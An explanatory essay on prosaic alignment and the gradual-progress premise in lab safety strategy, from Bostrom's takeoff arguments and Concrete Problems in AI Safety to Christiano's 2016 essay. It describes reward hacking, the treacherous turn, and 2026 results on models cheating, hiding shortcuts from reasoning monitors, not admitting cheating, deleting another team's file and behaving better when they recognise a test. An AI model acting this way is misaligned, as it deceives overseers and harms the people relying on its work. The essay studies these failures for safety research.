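# Prosaic alignment and the assumption of gradual AI progress in lab safety strategy, 2016 to 2022

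## What continuity means, and what was believed before 2016

Prosaic alignment is a branch of AI safety research. Its researchers try to make powerful AI do what people intend, and they assume that engineers will build that AI with methods much like today's, without first discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Paul Christiano named the approach in 2016. Over the next six years it became the main line of safety work at OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory opened in 2015, at DeepMind, a London laboratory Google had bought in 2014, and at Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

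Prosaic alignment rests on a broader assumption, the continuity premise. It holds that powerful AI will resemble present systems and arrive without large jumps, and that researchers can make it safe using what they learn from present systems. The small group of people who worried about advanced AI before 2016 mostly assumed instead that a single machine might surpass its makers within days.

### Basic terms

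A neural network is a program in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and sends a number onward. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a programmer. It runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) describes a network that learns from sonar recordings to tell submarines, mines and sea life apart better than human experts can, though nobody has worked out in advance which features of the sound matter.

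Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, usually on large amounts of data and with a lot of computing power. It became the dominant method in image and speech recognition in the early 2010s. Bostrom's survey of the field gives little sign that it was about to become dominant in most other areas of AI, since he treats neural networks as one technique among many, alongside genetic algorithms, decision trees and Bayesian networks.

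In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The rule that computes the score is called the reward function. Designers write it as a stand-in for what they want, but it can be wrong. For example, a function that gives a delivery robot points for each parcel it leaves on a doorstep will give it the same points for using the wrong doorstep.

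A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It generates text by repeatedly predicting a word and appending it. OpenAI's GPT models, the first of which appeared in 2018, are language models, as are the chatbots developed from them.

The meaning of "alignment" has shifted a little. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Later writers also apply the word to weaker systems, and usually mean that the system does what people intend.

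AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Transformative AI is a looser term for any AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and people disagree about how fast and how smooth it will be.

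### The picture from 2013 and 2014

The idea of an explosive takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could then do the same. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, tried to turn this into a question about returns on investment, asking how much further improvement an AI gets from each unit of improvement it makes to itself. He wrote this ratio as *k*, the symbol physicists use for the number of new neutrons each neutron in a nuclear reactor releases.

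If *k* is below one, self-improvement peters out because each round yields less than the one before. If *k* is slightly above one, AI becomes a growing part of the world economy, growth speeds up, and people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he had debated the matter online in late 2008. If *k* is far above one and a system can reinvest its gains at once, without waiting for new chip factories, the first AI past the threshold gets far ahead of everyone else.

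Yudkowsky argued for an intelligence explosion mainly from human evolution. Evolution did not need ten times as long for each further step in hominid intelligence, and a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Large gains in ability therefore do not seem to require exponentially growing effort or hardware. Natural selection produced those gains blindly, under steady external pressure. A system that redesigned itself, and became better at redesign as it went, ought to make similar gains much faster. The argument is weakest in its step from biology to engineering. Yudkowsky conceded that the impressive data come from a single species and that his model made only vague qualitative predictions.

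He also left open how long the self-improving phase would last, from seconds to years. He thought a theoretical breakthrough could set it off, but so could someone with the money to run existing algorithms on an unprecedented amount of hardware.

Bostrom put the same thought into an equation, which Katja Grace explained for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 6*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

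Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. At what Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself begins to supply most of the effort. If the effort is then proportional to the system's intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant, and each doubling takes less time than the last when recalcitrance falls. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not exclude a slow one.

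Grace thought the chapter's case for speed was weak. Bostrom had suggested that a human-level machine might improve abruptly by reading the whole internet or by moving onto far more hardware. Grace asked why such a machine would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Something close to this happened with language models, which were trained on much of the public web while still well short of human ability. She also found no quantitative evidence that one project's contribution to its own progress would come to rival the whole world's.

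Experts at the time did not agree that takeoff would be fast. In the surveys that Bostrom reports, the combined respondents gave superintelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI and a 75 percent chance within thirty. Bostrom warned that the samples were small, and he thought a short gap was more likely than the respondents did.

If one system can pull ahead that quickly, nobody can repair it afterwards. Yudkowsky concluded that plans that rely on people reacting to AIs and restraining them would probably fail in the long run, and that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving system could mostly determine the future. Bostrom expected such a system to resist changes to its final goals once it was running. In *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's reviewer inferred that people get only one chance to give it the right values.

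### The research this picture called for

On that view, a good test record cannot justify switching the machine on. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated this with an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, in which an evolutionary search for an oscillator produced a circuit that used the tracks of its own board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the seemingly relevant parts would never have found this design. A smarter-than-human system could find far stranger solutions, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal account of the problem such a system should solve before anyone built one. Their model was chess, where Claude Shannon had described in 1950 an idealized player that searches the tree of possible moves. Programmers can use that ideal to see what their practical shortcuts approximate.

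Their agenda, which MIRI published in December 2014, covers six topics. Four concern ideal reasoning: how an agent could model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should make decisions, how it should handle mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, and how it could trust a successor smarter than itself. The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the problem of making decisions. Each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If a deterministic program plays against an exact copy of itself, the two must make the same move, so they do better by cooperating. An agent using standard causal reasoning would nevertheless treat the copy's move as fixed and choose betrayal.

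The agenda's other two topics are value learning and error tolerance. One problem in error tolerance is to specify preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button, but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. This sounds trivial, but the agenda has no fully satisfactory solution. Soares and Fallenstein considered mistakes in the first version inevitable, so they thought the first version had to be one that people could still correct.

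None of this depends on neural networks or any other technique. The two researchers saw that as a strength, because a better understanding of the problem would help whether smarter-than-human systems came in ten years or a hundred. This generality was also a concession, since they said that aligning real systems would take significant effort and could hardly begin without working designs. In the discussion under *MIRI's technical research agenda* on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubted that a useful safety theory could come before the capability, and added that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

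If current AI systems are early versions of the dangerous ones, researchers already have something close to a working design and can start experimenting. MIRI itself moved some way in this direction when Taylor et al. (2016) set out eight research areas for aligning advanced machine-learning systems.

### Three claims in one premise

The continuity premise combines three claims. The resemblance claim is that people will build powerful AI with methods much like current deep learning. The gradualness claim is that capability will rise without large jumps above the earlier trend. The transfer claim is that what people learn by making present systems safe will still hold for much stronger ones.

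An AI system can closely resemble its predecessors and still be abruptly more capable. For example, a laboratory might train six neural networks by the same recipe, each with ten times the computing power of the last, and test them on the same hundred research problems. The first five might solve 8, 10, 13, 15 and 18 problems, and the sixth 90. An engineer would recognise every part of the sixth system, but nobody would have been ready for it. Yudkowsky's wealthy experimenter with too much hardware is an example of this kind of progress.

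Now suppose that deep learning stalls, and a rival school builds programs out of explicit logical rules that edit one another. These programs improve by a few percent a year for decades, with no surprises, until they outperform people at most work. But researchers can't apply the safety techniques they developed for neural networks, such as inspecting a network's internal activity, to these programs.

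Familiar methods and steady progress do not guarantee that an alignment method that works on current models will work on later ones. Suppose a company trains a coding model on scores from engineers who read each program it writes, and each new version writes programs 10% longer than the last. At a hundred lines, the engineers catch nearly every fault. Twenty-five versions later, the programs run to more than a thousand lines, the engineers skim, and the training rewards code that looks right to a tired reader. Each change was small, and nobody can say at which version the method stopped working.

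Bostrom had already described a more sinister case, the "treacherous turn", in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In his scenario, AI improves gradually over years and decades. Accidents become rarer as systems become smarter, and people infer from accurate data that smarter means safer. Researchers then test a more general system in a closed environment, and its behaviour gets better with each increase in intelligence. But the system cooperates only because cooperation serves its goals while it is weak. Once it is strong enough, the same goals favour seizing control, and its behaviour changes suddenly even if its capability grows gradually. So this argument, from the best-known book on fast takeoff, counts against the transfer claim even when progress is gradual.

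The transfer claim could also be true even if the others are false. For example, a mathematical guarantee of the kind MIRI hoped for would apply to an unfamiliar machine that arrived overnight, if the machine met the guarantee's assumptions.

### Smooth and slow, expected and desirable

"Gradual" progress follows a smooth curve, but a smooth curve can be very steep. Yudkowsky's example is Enrico Fermi's nuclear pile of December 1942. Its neutron multiplication factor, *k*, was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the reaction down after twenty-eight minutes, by which time it had grown about 16,000 times. Growth was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products. With the same *k* from prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same growth would have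 taken under a second and a half. Both curves are smooth exponentials, but only the slower one leaves time to push a control rod back in. Yudkowsky added that Fermi was safe because he understood the atoms; someone who had merely expected the pile's earlier readings to continue would not have been safe.

Economic forecasts have the same feature. Hanson doubted that one AI would race ahead of the rest of the world, yet predicted that a world economy running on machine minds would double somewhere between every month and every year, compared with roughly every fifteen years now. Christiano later defined slow takeoff as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles within one, which would also be far faster growth than any on record. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, warns that by speeding up research, AI could fit a century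 of technological progress into a few years, with hard-to-reverse decisions arriving in rapid succession.

Expecting gradual progress is also different from wanting it. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, his term for the explosive kind, but said it could be good or bad, depending on the system's goals. He thought that the larger the returns on self-improvement, the more the outcome would depend on what people decided beforehand. A developer who fears a jump may have good reason to release systems in small steps, even without believing that progress would otherwise be gradual.

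*Superintelligence* contains an argument of this sort, and *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's reasoning, breaks it into steps. The argument is that society will prepare seriously for superintelligence only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early starts from weaker technology and so takes longer to finish, which gives society more years of serious preparation. The argument requires these extra years to be worth more than the years lost if the early start also brings the dangerous system sooner. It doesn't require a forecast that progress will be gradual if everyone waits.

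## The 2016 paper Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In June 2016, six machine-learning researchers argued that safety research could begin immediately on existing systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined an accident as harmful behaviour that a system's designer did not intend, and described five problems behind such accidents that researchers could study by experiment. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group; John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. Amodei and Olah later helped to found Anthropic.

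*Concrete Problems* was written by machine-learning researchers for others in their field. MIRI's agenda, published eighteen months earlier, had called for work on logic and decision theory. *Concrete Problems* instead discusses safety in terms of classifiers and reinforcement learning, reviews the machine-learning literature, and suggests experiments for each problem, some as simple as balancing a simulated pole on a cart.

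### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues sorted five safety problems by what goes wrong. The wrong objective may lead to side effects or reward hacking. If the objective is right but impractical to evaluate often, the problem is scalable oversight. A system with a good objective can still learn badly, which raises the problems of safe exploration and distributional shift. The paper illustrates all five with a fictional robot that cleans an office.

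Negative side effects arise because an objective that covers one task leaves out everything else. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its path if that is slightly faster. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but not for every object in the building. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version measures how far the room is from its starting state, but a robot with this penalty would also resist changes that people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, so that only the robot's own changes count. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that switches off its motors while carrying a heavy box will drop it. The measure also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan can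 be described as constant or as always changing.

In reward hacking, a system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes. Bleach use normally goes with clean floors, but a robot rewarded for how much bleach it uses can pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues also pointed out that a sensor or a circuit has to compute the reward, so a capable enough agent could tamper with it. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce that person.

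"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes, as one remedy, making the reward function an agent too. This second agent would search for situations that the first system rates highly and a human rates poorly, and training would then correct those errors. It would have to be more powerful, in some sense, than the system it checks. The paper also suggests trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would not exploit. Exploiting one would stop the agent. The paper warns that a sufficiently capable agent might "see through" the trip wire and do its damage elsewhere.

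Scalable oversight covers ways for people to judge AI work that is too long, costly or difficult to check directly. The best reward for an office-cleaning robot might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward in only a small share of episodes, perhaps 10%, although its performance in all of them counts. To do well, it has to learn which more easily obtained signals predict the true reward, and when they are reliable. The robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" is a good guide, and later that visible dirt is one it can check more easily. If it hid mess under a rug, visible dirt would no longer predict the result of a careful inspection, so training should discourage this.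 Christiano later developed a more ambitious approach, iterated amplification, in which a person works with copies of a model to supervise its successor.

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it can't predict. In a video game this loses some points, but a cleaning robot that experiments with mopping might put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers usually handle this with fixed rules, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. Fixed rules work when the designers can list the possible disasters, but a power grid has too many to list. One alternative uses an older controller that people already trust, together with a model of the environment. The learner may try an action only if the model predicts that the trusted controller could recover from the result, so safety depends on the accuracy of the model's predictions.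 For instance, a drone may dive as long as the model predicts that the controller could still pull it out.

Distributional shift means that a system meets different inputs in use from those in training. It may then perform badly and also be confident that it is performing well. Amodei and colleagues called the training distribution *p*₀ and the later one *p*\*. Suppose that the correct output *y* for a given input *x* is the same in both, so that *p*₀(*y*|*x*) = *p*\*(*y*|*x*). An engineer can then estimate performance in the new setting by giving each training example the weight

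*p*\*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)

If noisy recordings make up 1% of a speech system's training data and half of what it hears in use, each noisy example gets a weight of 50 and each clean one about a half. In a set of 1,000 recordings, half of the estimate depends on just ten, so it is very uncertain. The method gives no estimate for a kind of noise that never occurred in training. Amodei and colleagues were more worried about the opening assumption. Nobody can test it without correct answers from the new setting, so the system could fail silently.

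These were sketches, and progress on them was uneven. DeepMind turned several of the problems into small test games in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). As the researchers expected, standard agents learned to maximise the visible reward but did poorly on the designers' hidden measure of performance. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reports partial success on side effects with inverse reward design, in which the agent treats the reward function it receives as an incomplete statement of what its designer wanted.

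### The boat race

In December 2016 Amodei, by then at OpenAI, and Jack Clark described a well-known example of reward hacking, a boat-racing agent, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. The agent played CoastRunners, a game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark because they assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

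The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The fault lay in the points, which Google DeepMind (2020), in an analysis of the same boat, described as a shaping reward, an extra reward on the way to a goal that makes learning easier. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless each position on the course has a value and the agent earns the difference in value between its current position and its previous one. The agent then gains nothing by circling, because its gains and losses cancel out when it returns to where it started.

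That repair works only when someone has noticed the fault and can assign a value to every position. Clark and Amodei suggested broader remedies. The agent could imitate human players, receive human feedback on its races, or train on many similar games and infer a common-sense reward for the new one. They cautioned that an agent trained on many racing games may learn that leaving the road carries only a small penalty, and wrongly apply that lesson in a setting where the consequences are severe.

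The boat example is weak evidence of danger, since the failure was harmless and obvious to anyone who watched. But it showed that an ordinary learning algorithm could produce the problem without anyone building a special demonstration.

### How the paper treats superintelligence

The introduction cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an example of the extreme scenarios that had featured heavily in public discussion. Amodei and colleagues argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They did not say the scenarios were wrong, and in their conclusion they called the risk of larger accidents "more difficult to gauge" than that of small ones. They also acknowledged that MIRI had studied some of the same problems, "albeit at a more philosophical level".

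This wording allowed readers who dismissed superintelligence and readers who feared it to support the same experiments, but it also left the connection between those experiments and very powerful AI largely unargued. Amodei and colleagues argued that the problems would grow because reinforcement learning was becoming more promising, agents were moving into more complex environments, and systems were acting with less human supervision. They offered little support for the claim that solutions found on present systems would keep working, beyond the judgement that such research was likely to be "robustly useful across a broad variety of potential risks", in the short and the long term.

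Some of the paper's own remarks count against that judgement. It notes that developers of simple systems can often correct reward hacking as they go. For example, a company that finds a fault in its advertising software replaces it and loses some revenue. The paper predicts that the problem will become more severe with agents that act over longer periods. Its warning about trip wires also describes a safety method that stops working because the system has improved.

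### Which parts of the premise the agenda needs

The agenda doesn't depend on any of the premise's three claims if it is treated as ordinary engineering. A factory benefits from a robot that doesn't break things, whatever form powerful AI takes. If the research is also meant to prepare for transformative AI, it depends heavily on the transfer claim. Many of its methods also depend on the resemblance claim, though its statements of the problems do so less. It depends little on the gradualness claim, since Amodei and colleagues didn't forecast how fast AI would progress.

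Reward hacking is the clearest case of a problem that would remain without deep learning. The circuit that came to work as a radio, which MIRI had used as a warning and which also appears in *Concrete Problems*, was produced by an evolutionary search. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper from 2022, proves a related result that does not refer to neural networks. It defines a stand-in reward as unhackable if raising the expected stand-in score can never lower the expected true one. When the agent may choose among all possible strategies, including random ones, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant or if both rank every strategy the same way. Useful unhackable pairs exist for restricted sets of strategies.

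The remedies are less general. An adversarial checker has to stay ahead of the system it checks, and a sudden jump in that system's capability might leave the existing checker far behind. This is one of the few places where the agenda implicitly relies on gradual progress, though a laboratory could avoid this problem if the same advance also improved the checker.

Work on side effects is in a similar position. A penalty based on comparing a machine's effects with those of doing nothing would apply to any machine that pursues an explicit goal, however it was built. But Amodei and colleagues also proposed learning the penalty from many tasks, and a penalty learned this way depends on the kinds of system and tasks that produced it.

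Semi-supervised reinforcement learning depends on future systems resembling current ones, because it presupposes a system that learns from rewards. It also assumes that careful human judgement is reliable and merely expensive. If a system's work becomes so difficult that people can't tell good from bad however much they inspect it, choosing carefully when to inspect won't help. A sudden jump in AI capabilities would create this problem without warning, but gradual progress could also lead to it.

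Safe exploration is the problem most closely tied to current methods, since a program built from logical rules might never need to explore. In a learning system, the region where the agent is allowed to explore has to be safe even if the agent takes actions the designers haven't thought of, and a much more capable agent would find more of these actions.

Distributional shift affects anything that learns from examples, and the weighting formula is the same for a decision tree as for a neural network. The transfer claim involves the same problem, because someone who tests a safety method on weak models and applies it to strong ones has moved from *p*₀ to *p*\*, usually without any examples from *p*\*.

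### Reward hacking in 2026

The boat's designers could see that it was not racing. A language model that has learned to seek high scores from the automated grader that scores its answers in training is harder to detect, because it behaves exactly like a model that does what its developers intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run meant only to improve its abilities, without safety training. They made two duplicates of each copy and trained each duplicate on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave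 both duplicates a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Stage of o3's training | Promise broken when the grader supposedly rewards completion | Promise broken when it supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points at the earlier stage and 78 at the late one. The trend was stronger on some tests than others, and a run without safety training cannot show how the released o3 behaved. Developers normally correct a wrong strategy by adding training cases in which it scores badly. Højmark and colleagues explained that this may fail because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on the new cases too, leaving training nothing to penalise.

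Google had a related problem when training put pressure on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before answering. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

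Signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If those signs track the real number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed about level, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. Such pressure amounts to another faulty reward function, because it penalizes the model for admitting a shortcut, and the model can easily avoid the penalty by not mentioning it.

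Reward hacking is also common in finished models, though the rates vary widely. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported in July that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it. In December the safety firm Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is also a side effect in the terms of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

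A gap that wide between models of the same year suggests that developers can do a lot about the problem. Low rates may also mean that a model has recognised the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a planted opportunity to cheat, much like the trip wires of 2016. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). peralice did the experiment in a couple of days and called it very tentative, but the result matches the failure that Amodei and colleagues had predicted for trip wires.

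The persistence of reward hacking since 2016 is weaker evidence for the resemblance claim than it might seem, because the problem would probably have persisted even if some other method had replaced deep learning. The boat agent and the models of 2026 are both neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which fits the claim. But an evolved circuit had exploited its surroundings long before either, and the theorem gives reason to expect the same wherever a system optimises an imperfect proxy for the intended goal.

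The 2016 paper's description of the problem carried over well from a video game to systems that write software, but its remedies have carried over less reliably. Amodei and colleagues suggested training on many different distributions, hoping that a system that did well on all of them would also do well on a new one. Højmark and colleagues doubt that wider training alone can remove reward-seeking, because following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. They expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely on that strategy more.

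## Paul Christiano's case for aligning AI built by known methods, 2016

On 19 November 2016, five months after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Paul Christiano published the essay "Prosaic AI alignment", which he had first called "Prosaic AI control". It gave a reason to expect work on known methods to matter for very powerful AI, which *Concrete Problems* had not done. In a roundup, *my recent posts*, Christiano summarized the essay as arguing that research "should first consider the case where AI involves no 'unknown unknowns'".

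Christiano argued that the case of AI built by known methods was likely and dangerous enough for researchers to address first, though he did not predict that AI would be built this way.

### The steps of the essay

Christiano used the name "prosaic AGI" for AGI that needs no new ideas about how thinking works. He thought it had become a real possibility because, over thirty years, learning algorithms with lots of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required people to understand thinking first.

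Christiano expected engineers to train such a system by reinforcement learning, since he thought other approaches would need new ideas to exceed human performance. But reinforcement learning requires a reward that a computer can calculate, and nobody knew how to calculate what people want. His example was an organisation run entirely by software and rewarded for profit. While it is weak, the law can restrain it, and people benefit from its cheap products even if it reinvests everything it earns. A much stronger version might influence government policy, manipulate people or extort money, and neither its shareholders nor the police could stop it.

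The researcher Alex Turner later objected that reward shapes how a system thinks but need not become its goal, so well-chosen rewards might produce a system that carries out human wishes. Christiano accepted that a system trained on reward need not be trying to get reward, but replied that nobody knew which rewards to choose.

People could also agree to be cautious, by weakening these systems or refusing to let them act alone. But anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and if the systems were powerful enough, a few defectors could overtake everyone else. Christiano compared this to nuclear weapons. Five days earlier, in *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) had granted that solving AI control only delays the need for global coordination, though he still thought the work could do a lot of good. He believed that humanity would probably cope with prosaic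 AGI even if nobody had solved alignment, but he saw a significant risk of trouble.

Christiano listed several things that would raise the risk, starting with surprisingly rapid AI progress. Others were political tension and a "hardware overhang", a stock of computing power that a new method could suddenly put to use. He did not claim in the essay that progress would be gradual. He made that argument separately in 2018, and nothing in the 2016 essay depends on it.

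Christiano argued that building prosaic AGI would teach people little about aligning it. If it needs no new ideas about intelligence, building it won't reveal any. Engineers would learn which details work, and having the system to study might make alignment researchers several times more efficient, but he did not think it would take them from having no idea how to proceed to having a solution. In 2016 a programmer could already write code that might become superhuman at reinforcement learning, given enough computing power and tuning, but nobody could write even experimental code for the alignment proposals Christiano considered.

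This step in the argument holds better for theoretical knowledge than for practical experience. Researchers can learn from a trained model whether it deceives them, or how it responds to simple oversight, without learning anything new about intelligence. Christiano came to put more weight on such work. In *AMA*, a 2021 online question session, he said he wanted strong teams aligning state-of-the-art models, partly because they would learn what that takes in practice. The laboratories' later case for learning from each release relies on the kind of experience that Christiano, in his 2016 essay, expected to matter less.

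If waiting brings little, work can start now. Christiano argued that the existing proposals hardly depended on details that engineers had yet to settle, and he put a limit on what ignorance of those details could cost. Suppose AGI will use one of three designs, with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each needs a completely different alignment method. An hour spent on the likeliest design has a 50% chance of being useful. An hour spent by someone who knows the design in advance is certain to be, so the knowledge doubles the hour's expected value. In general it multiplies that value by at most

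1 / (probability of the likeliest design)

With a hundred equally likely designs, the factor would be 100, and starting early would look much worse. Christiano thought the details most likely to be critical were large architectural choices, of which there were few. When a reader questioned the formula, Christiano explained that it covers only the first bit of effort, which would go to the most likely design, and that an unlucky researcher could lose far more.

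### The priority argument in numbers

Christiano concluded that prosaic AGI "should probably be the largest focus" of alignment research, and gave three reasons why the case was important. One was that he saw a reasonable chance, more than 10%, that prosaic AGI would be built. He guessed that someone in 1990, if forced to write down a concrete way to build AGI, could easily have given a probability of 10 to 20% to the same cluster of methods.

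He also expected that an AGI that needed new ideas would still use many of the same techniques, so some of the work would carry over. He guessed that an hour of alignment research was perhaps ten times more important if AI arrived within 15 years than if it came later, since research has diminishing returns and an early arrival leaves less time for it. He also thought an AGI that came early was more likely to be prosaic.

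A deliberately crude sum shows how a 10% case can come first. Assume that prosaic AGI always arrives early and every other kind arrives late. Multiply each probability by the value of an hour's work in that case, with an hour in the late case counting as one:

| Chance of prosaic AGI | Value of an hour if AGI comes early | Weight of the prosaic case | Weight of everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
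| 10% | 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 10 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The top row uses Christiano's figures, and the prosaic case only just wins. It loses if either figure is half as large.

The assumption about timing also makes the case look stronger than it is. Suppose instead that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years, and that 30% of early AGI and 5% of late AGI would be prosaic. The overall chance of prosaic AGI is still 10%, but other kinds of AGI can now come early too, so prosaic AGI has a weight of 0.64 against 2.16 for everything else. The weighting raises its share from 10% to about 23%, well short of half.

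That could still make it the largest single focus, because "everything else" is a collection of designs that nobody had described in 2016, and researchers can't easily work on a design they can't describe. The sum also leaves out work that would carry over to other designs, and counting that work would strengthen Christiano's conclusion. But the sum depends on work on prosaic AGI making progress, which several people at MIRI doubted.

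### Could anyone align such a system?

MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) called it plausible that future AGI would share many qualities with present machine learning. Taylor et al. had already required that solutions keep working on much more capable systems, and rejected any that depended on a system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. Christiano wanted such solutions too, but he and MIRI disagreed about whether they existed for AI that nobody understood in depth.

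Jessica Taylor, the lead author of that agenda, set out the intuitions on both sides and checked MIRI's with Nate Soares. Taylor called a system "messy" if it was found by a search such as gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a neural network's weights. She called a system "principled" if people had built it from a theory of good reasoning. Both sides believed that a highly intelligent system could have worthless goals, and that advanced systems would tend to gather resources and deceive their operators.

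MIRI's main argument was that a principled design lets programmers understand why a system behaves as it does. For example, they know why a chess program modelled on Shannon's ideal player chose a move. A network trained to predict the answers to mathematical problems may become good at judging statements it can't yet prove, but its engineers will understand such judgement no better than before. They would need some other reason to believe that the system is aligned, and MIRI's researchers found it hard to imagine one.

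Christiano thought that most technical problems are either solvable or impossible for an identifiable reason, so researchers should keep proposing solutions and looking for reasons they might fail. He also thought that good reasoning might be as messy as biology, in which case a clean theory would never produce the most capable systems. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and were unlikely to build better systems than everyone else, so they needed a way to align whatever others built.

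In the essay, Christiano had responded to the claim that the problem was unsolvable. He argued that anyone who makes such a claim has to rule out every possible solution, and that no argument from MIRI came near that standard. He also argued that if the problem really was unsolvable, the world needed to know, because no one could then catch up on alignment after building AGI, and only coordination could prevent a catastrophe. He thought AI researchers would probably need very strong evidence that the problem was unsolvable before they seriously considered another approach.

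A similar argument to the first answer weakens Christiano's case. Taylor pointed out that finding one good AI system may be far easier than finding a way to align any system that others happen to build. Although MIRI has to rule out every solution to show that Christiano will fail, his plan has to work for every capable design.

In the comments, Wei Dai, an independent researcher, asked whether Christiano wanted a single procedure that would turn any AI into an equally efficient aligned one for a fixed amount of extra work. Dai thought this was obviously impossible. Christiano narrowed the goal to a separate recipe for each line of AI research, whose cost would grow more slowly than the cost of the research itself. For example, if a project became a hundred times more expensive, aligning its product might become only ten times more expensive. He suspected that such recipes existed for only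 some lines of research, and hoped that a proof of failure for the others would persuade people to treat them with care.

Another commenter expected a steep trade-off between safety and performance. Christiano agreed that alignment would add some overhead, but saw no reason to assume it would be 100% rather than 1%. Neither side had much evidence, since nobody had yet aligned a powerful system. Christiano also named a case that might put his most ambitious goal out of reach, a translation system that models how people judge translations and then searches for the one they would rate highest.

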